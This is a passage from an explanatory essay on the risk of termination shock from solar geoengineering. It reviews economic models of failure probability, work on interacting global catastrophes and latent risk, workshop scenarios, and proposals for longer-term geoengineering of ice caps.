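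Some of Baum and colleagues' advice applies whether DV is positive or negative, most clearly their advice to cut emissions. Cutting emissions reduces the danger from climate change if nobody uses SAI, and reduces the masked warming if somebody does. It also slows ocean acidification. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that cuts could hurt the economy and leave society more vulnerable to other shocks, but they expect the overall effect to be good.

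They also recommend supporting self-sufficient communities, preferably in isolated places, with the skills and tools to farm and build machines. These communities would have to cope with rapid warming without outside help. They would also be useful after many other kinds of disaster, including ones unrelated to SAI.

The advice for governments that decide to spray is to spread the ability to do so across many regions and political systems. Suppose this kept SAI running through half of the disasters in the invented example, and that each of those disasters was then no more dangerous than it would have been in a world without SAI. The total with SAI would fall from 1.0% to 0.7%, enough to make DV positive. This advice doesn't help anyone who has accepted the Ulysses argument, because governments must develop the capacity before they can spread it.

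Governments could also use fewer particles and accept some of the warming in return for a smaller rebound. Suggestions in Scientific American include reflectors in orbit, which could be designed to stay in place through a collapse.

### Putting a price on termination

Economists have recently begun to assign an annual probability to termination and compare the expected damage with and without geoengineering. They measure damage in money or welfare, so their comparisons include the ordinary climate harms that Baum and colleagues' rule leaves out.

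In *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics*, Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues (2026) assume that SRM can fail in any year and, once it fails, never restarts. A 0.5% chance of failure each year means an almost 40% chance over a century. They calculate the damage for each possible year of failure, weight it by the probability that SRM fails in that year, and add the case in which it never fails.

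Their main innovation is to make catastrophic damage depend on how fast the planet warms. They treat 0.15 °C per decade as safe. At eight times that rate, or 1.2 °C per decade, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe. It costs a quarter of world output if the planet is then 3 °C above preindustrial levels, and the raised risk lasts for the rest of the century.

If the world never cuts emissions, SRM has to mask 2.13 °C of warming by 2100 in the main scenario. SRM is then worthwhile only if its annual risk of failure is at most about 0.5%, unless the masked warming returns slowly after a failure. If the return takes 20 years, SRM is worthwhile at risks of up to 4.5% a year. Losses are greatest at a risk of around 3% a year, because programs with a higher risk tend to fail earlier, before they have masked much warming.

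SRM is more often worthwhile when emissions cuts begin early. If they begin in 2030, SRM needs to mask only 0.39 °C of warming in 2100, and it is worthwhile in most of the cases Estrada and colleagues tried, except when the warming returns in less than five years. If cuts begin in 2050, the warming usually has to take more than 13 years to return for SRM to be worthwhile.

They also compared programs of different sizes across annual failure risks of 0–10% and return times of 1–20 years. With emissions cuts starting in 2030, a program providing 0.3 °C of cooling made things worse in 9.7% of the combinations, and one providing 2 °C did so in 59.4%. With no cuts, the figures were 25.7% and 95.9%. The percentages depend on the ranges they chose, but the pattern supports Baum and colleagues' advice to cut emissions and mask less warming.

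The harm from failure is much less certain. Under Estrada and colleagues' formula, steady warming of 1 °C per decade gives a catastrophe a chance of about 6%, while 1.7 °C per decade makes it almost certain. The best estimates of warming in the first decade after a sudden stop span that range. Estrada and colleagues call their numerical results illustrative, and this sensitivity to the warming rate is a good reason to read them that way.

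They are more confident about a paradox of governance. They expect the world to turn to SRM only after failing to cooperate on emissions, and they think a world that cooperates so badly would struggle to run SRM safely. This argument has some merit, but dealing with emissions is far harder than running SRM. Hartzmark and Shue put the cost of a full-scale SAI program at $10–20 billion a year and the cost of dealing with emissions at around $1 trillion. Countries that won't pay to deal with emissions might still pay for SAI.

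Hartzmark and Shue reach a more favorable result with a termination risk of 0.5% a year. They also assume that geoengineering can't be restarted and that termination permanently lowers productivity, by 12.5% if carbon dioxide has reached 800 parts per million. In their model, that level would cause about 3.5 °C of warming without geoengineering. Welfare is still higher with geoengineering, in their baseline and across a range of other assumptions. Cheap clean energy or carbon removal often arrives before spraying starts, and when spraying does begin, it prevents decades of damage before much masked warming builds up. The result can reverse if termination is very likely and does substantial harm even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

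The two teams disagree mostly about future emissions and how much harm rapid warming does. If emissions never fall, a failure risk of 0.5% a year is near Estrada and colleagues' limit. Hartzmark and Shue, who allow for technological breakthroughs, find that risk acceptable. Hellman's estimate of the risk of nuclear war is twice as high, at 1% a year. If every US–Russia nuclear war ended SAI for good, war alone would push the failure risk above Estrada and colleagues' limit for a rapid return of the warming.

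But a war like that would wreck the economy with or without SAI. Estrada and colleagues assume the same fast-growing economy whether or not SRM fails, so they count wealth that the war would already have destroyed as a loss from termination. Termination after a collapse would probably cost less in dollars than they calculate, because there would be less left to lose. It could still raise the odds of permanent destruction more, because the survivors would have so little to fall back on.

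## How does the paper treat interacting catastrophes, and who has built on it?

Estrada and colleagues give SRM a chance of failing each year without specifying a cause. Baum and colleagues objected to the same omission in an earlier economic study by Goes and others (2011), which found that SAI might fail a cost-benefit test because the spraying could stop. Baum and colleagues thought the cause affected both how likely a stop was and how much damage it would do.

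This is an instance of Baum and colleagues' general thesis that global catastrophic risks cannot be assessed one at a time. Catastrophes affect one another, and so do the measures people take against them. They describe five kinds of interaction, most of which appear in the SAI scenario.

| Interaction | Their example | In the SAI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe causes another | Climate change causes a loss of biodiversity | A collapse stops the spraying and so causes termination shock |
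| Two together do more harm than they would apart | Several smaller events combine to cause human extinction | The warming strikes people who are already short of food |
| One offsets another | A nuclear winter arrives during intense global warming | After a nuclear war, soot outweighs the lost SAI for some years |
| A measure against one risk worsens another | Nuclear power cuts emissions but helps nuclear weapons spread | SAI holds back warming but makes a later collapse more dangerous |
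| A measure reduces several risks at once | Food stockpiles, seed banks, isolated refuges, space colonies | None, though the self-sufficient communities they recommend would do this |

The invented example from the decision rule shows how much an analyst can miss by assessing each risk separately. With or without SAI, that analyst would find a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 2% chance that such a catastrophe would cause permanent destruction. The analyst would also dismiss the risk of a sudden stop as negligible, so the total risk would be 0.4% with SAI and 0.8% without it. Allowing for termination shock after a collapse raises the total with SAI to 1.0%, which reverses the decision.

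Baum and colleagues compare their scenario to the "singular chain of events" that Tonn and MacGregor described in 2009, in which several smaller events combine to cause human extinction. In the SAI scenario, a technology links the events. A pandemic has almost no direct effect on global temperature, so it could cause rapid warming only if people were already relying on aircraft to keep the temperature down.

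### Why they wrote a scenario

Baum and colleagues chose to write a scenario partly because a scenario can include any mix of events, so one account can cover a pandemic, a fleet of aircraft and a failed harvest. They also think working through scenarios trains people to recognize patterns, which helps even when real events differ in the details.

They had a further reason, based on the economics of climate change. If a few scenarios account for most of the expected loss, studying those few closely improves the final estimate more than studying every scenario equally. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman had found that the case for cutting emissions depends largely on the small chance of catastrophic warming. Geoengineering could prevent such warming, so Baum and colleagues argue that a proper analysis has to include it and the ways it might fail.

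A drawback of using a scenario is that it provides no probability. A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one, although every added step makes it less likely. This story requires a large geoengineering program, continued high emissions, a global collapse, no restart within months, and survivors who would have recovered if the climate had stayed the same. Baum and colleagues call it a family of scenarios and explore only some of them. This breadth helps a little because the story doesn't depend on any one kind of collapse.

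### Latent risk

The paper had 39 citations by September 2022, and the related literature is small. In *Report of a workshop on Managing the contribution of Solar Radiation Modification*, Futerman and Beard cite only three works on how SRM might contribute to global catastrophic risk: the 2013 paper, Halstead's paper, and one by Tang and Kemp.

Tang and Kemp have developed the idea the most, in a paper first published in 2021 and reissued as a book chapter in 2024. They credit Baum and colleagues with the term "double-catastrophes", then ask more broadly how SAI could contribute to a global catastrophe and consider four ways. They define a global catastrophe as the loss of 10–25% of the world's population together with the disruption of at least one critical global system.

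1. SAI could do enough harm by itself. It could reduce monsoon rainfall, for example, or damage the ozone layer if operators chose the wrong particles. Tang and Kemp find no known effect that comes close to a global catastrophe, though they can't rule out an unknown tipping point.
2. SAI could interact with other hazards, either by triggering them or by making them worse. War is the only one they think it could plausibly trigger. A large volcanic eruption would be awkward, because operators would have to cut back within weeks and perhaps spray more in the opposite hemisphere, while governments argued over what to do.
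3. SAI could add to systemic risk, in which small stresses spread through connected systems. (One ship blocking the Suez Canal in 2021 caused losses of roughly $6–10 billion.) SAI could shift harvests and food prices, change where diseases spread, strain international relations and give hackers a tempting target. The effects on farming and health look modest but very uncertain.
4. SAI could carry latent risk, a danger that lies dormant in normal times and becomes active after another disaster. Termination shock after a collapse is the main example.

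Tang and Kemp judge latent risk to be the largest of the four, partly because they find so little risk in the first and third. They also point out that termination shock could follow, and worsen, any global disaster big enough to stop the flights, and that SAI ties the climate to the world economy, so a failure of one could cause the other to fail. They limit the claim to the very worst disasters and to programs masking a lot of warming.

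Tang and Kemp's ranking depends somewhat on how they sort the harms. They discuss solar storms, pandemics and nuclear war under interactions, but most of the extra damage comes from termination shock, which their summary lists under latent risk. They also write that there is "low uncertainty" that termination shock would be catastrophic, while conceding that the evidence on its effects is limited. The crop studies don't justify that much confidence. Latent risk does look like the most serious of the four dangers, but Tang and Kemp mostly found the other three to be modest or poorly understood.

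Parker and Irvine's point about losing modern farming and medicine in the same disaster raises a more basic difficulty, which is that SAI would not be the only technology whose failure hurt the survivors. Dependence on modern farming and medicine also meets Tang and Kemp's definition of a latent risk. A world that relies on synthetic fertilizer has far more people than it could feed without it, much as a world that relies on SAI would have more greenhouse gas in the air than it could comfortably tolerate without SAI.

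This is a fair point against treating SAI as uniquely dangerous, but it doesn't reduce the added danger. Survivors would face the warming on top of the loss of fertilizer and medicine. People already depend on fertilizer, but they can still choose how much warming to mask. Tang and Kemp therefore favor masking less of it and using a mix of methods that wouldn't all fail together, noting that trees aren't vulnerable to solar storms.

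They also say their four categories echo "Climate Endgame", a 2022 paper on catastrophic climate change that Kemp led. This resemblance is between two of Kemp's own papers, and it isn't evidence that "Climate Endgame" drew on Baum and colleagues.

### Stopping SRM without a collapse

The Cambridge workshop in March 2023 grew out of an exercise in which participants wrote stories about SRM between 2030 and 2050. The organizers encouraged them to focus on futures with a higher risk of global catastrophe. According to Futerman and Beard, every plausible catastrophe discussed at the workshop involved severe climate impacts, termination shock or conflict between countries.

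Several of the terminations had political causes. In one scenario, a major power that had tolerated SRM turns against it, perhaps because its citizens blame the spraying for a heat wave. It threatens war unless the program stops, and the other countries give in because they fear war more than warming. Other participants worried about a change of government in a country that did much of the spraying, particularly the United States, though some thought such a stop might last only until the next election.

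These stories matter for an assumption in Baum and colleagues' equation, that termination without a collapse is so unlikely that it can be dropped. The assumption relies on governments recognizing that a sudden stop would hurt them. In the workshop's version, termination requires only that one powerful government misjudges the danger and that others would rather not fight. Those other governments could still try to negotiate a gradual phase-out, so the assumption may be roughly right. But it is less certain than it looks, and if it is wrong, the case against SAI is stronger.

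Participants said little about how termination shock would actually produce a global catastrophe, which Futerman and Beard attribute partly to a lack of research. In their report, they call for models of how a stop would affect both the climate and society, including the worst plausible cases and the ways people might adapt. They also propose modeling "wild" deployments, in which countries keep changing where they spray, brighten clouds over their own regions without coordinating, or cool the planet too much. The participants didn't necessarily endorse these proposals, and some feared that studying wild deployments would draw in national security agencies.

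### Putting interruptions into the models

Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Robust assessment of Solar Radiation Modification risks and uncertainties must include shocks*, explain why ordinary climate scenarios leave such events out. Modelers usually fix the world's population, economy and politics in advance and then calculate the climate that results. This works for greenhouse gases because the climate responds to them over decades, so brief shocks average out. Even the COVID-19 pandemic had very little effect on the global climate. But SRM acts within years, so a broken agreement or a war could quickly change the temperature.

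Sanderson and colleagues want models to combine three feedback loops. In the slow one, emissions warm the planet and the damage gradually changes climate policy. In the fast one, governments respond to the weather by changing or stopping SRM, sometimes after wrongly blaming it for a natural extreme. In the third, SRM changes political conditions, for instance by weakening the will to cut emissions or by breaking up alliances.

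They then sketch five kinds of world, according to who controls SRM and why:

- Countries cooperate on a reliable, temporary program.
- They cooperate imperfectly and muddle through.
- Rival powers use SRM against one another.
- A coalition cools the planet to suit itself.
- SRM works so well that countries stop bothering to cut emissions.

The risk of interruption is high in the world of rival powers and low in the last one, where the program is global and technically successful. Yet a double catastrophe would do the most damage in the last world, because a dependable program would mask more warming every year and a severe pandemic could stop it however well it was run. Sanderson and colleagues had rated the reliability of the program itself, but the collapse that Baum and colleagues describe starts outside the program.

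The January 2026 preprint does not cite Baum and colleagues, Tang and Kemp or "Climate Endgame", so it is best seen as parallel work. The connection came afterward, in the public review of *Robust assessment*. Futerman, one of the reviewers, pointed to the 2013 paper in February and noted that the framework left out society's vulnerability to catastrophic shocks, even though such a shock was among the likelier causes of termination. Sanderson agreed in March and quoted a new passage in which each shock leaves society less able to withstand the next. It cites Baum and colleagues for the argument that SRM is most likely to stop when stopping would do the most harm. (The reply's reference list gives their paper the title of a different work, "Long-term trajectories of human civilization".)

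This is clear evidence of influence, but the new passage stretches the argument a little by listing a financial crisis among the shocks that could end SRM. Parker and Irvine's cost figures suggest that a large economy could keep paying for SRM even through a severe depression.

The same group has also begun to simulate interruptions. In *Beyond best-case SRM*, Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) connected FaIR, a simple climate model, to a program that makes SRM fail at random. They found that SRM under poor conditions could cause more climate damage than no SRM. Sudden stops produced far faster warming than in conventional scenarios, and long-run damage also grew if SRM strongly discouraged emissions cuts. Their conference abstract reports no magnitudes. The results show that these outcomes are possible under the failure rules they chose, but not how likely they are.

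Daniele Visioni, who co-chairs the project that coordinates SRM experiments across climate models, complained that the January preprint ignored existing simulations of termination, delayed deployment and volcanic eruptions during SAI. Sanderson and colleagues withdrew their statement that such risks were "un-modeled". Visioni also argued that chaotic scenarios are a poor way to study chaos. He would rather run orderly experiments and use them to build fast approximations of the climate models, like the one Farley and colleagues used to study interrupted SAI.

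That seems right for temperature, because researchers can use a fast approximation to test thousands of patterns of stopping and restarting. But the approximation can't show how people without fuel or fertilizer would cope with the result, which is the part of the double catastrophe that most needs evidence. Sanderson and colleagues propose loops that at least allow for society getting weaker, though they haven't modeled survivors either.

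Ben Kravitz, another climate modeler, recommended rejecting the preprint. "Risk is not a set of 'what ifs'," he wrote, since assessing a risk means assigning probabilities and consequences. The criticism also applies to Baum and colleagues, because thirteen years later nobody can reliably estimate the P(D\*) in their equation.

### A thousand years of spraying

In *Should we geoengineer larger ice caps?*, Haqq-Misra (2015) considers a program that would have to run uninterrupted for far longer. Ice reflects sunlight, so a planet with more ice absorbs less heat. As a result, the same amount of sunlight can support more than one stable climate, depending on the planet's earlier climate. In simple models the Earth can have no ice caps, small ones like today's, large ones reaching as far as about 30° latitude, or ice everywhere.

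Haqq-Misra suggests that strong geoengineering, kept up for a thousand years or more, could move the planet from small ice caps to large ones. This might leave the world as much as 10 °C colder. Huge numbers of people and much farming would have to move, but the new climate would better withstand greenhouse gases and the slow brightening of the Sun. The ice would keep the planet cool after people stopped spraying, which would remove the main weakness of ordinary SAI.

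Until then, the program would be exposed to the danger that he, Baum and Maher had described two years earlier. He cites their paper to say that halting geoengineering early could make civilization more vulnerable to other threats. He warns that a failure partway through could undo the progress and even start a climate catastrophe through rapid warming. He says the program could succeed only with structures to keep it going for millennia. He doesn't describe these structures, and he acknowledges that such a commitment has little precedent in human history.

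The program would be unlikely to run for a thousand years without interruption. If wars or other disasters had a constant 1% chance of stopping it each year, its chance of running uninterrupted would be about 1 in 23,000. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance would be only 37%. But people might be able to restart the program, and a gap of a few months would do little harm. Its long-term success would depend much more on whether people could restart it after a disaster than on whether they could avoid disasters altogether.

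Haqq-Misra offers the idea mainly to ask which climate people should want in the long run. He is more cautious about geoengineering for present-day warming, and suggests that it may serve best as a last resort.
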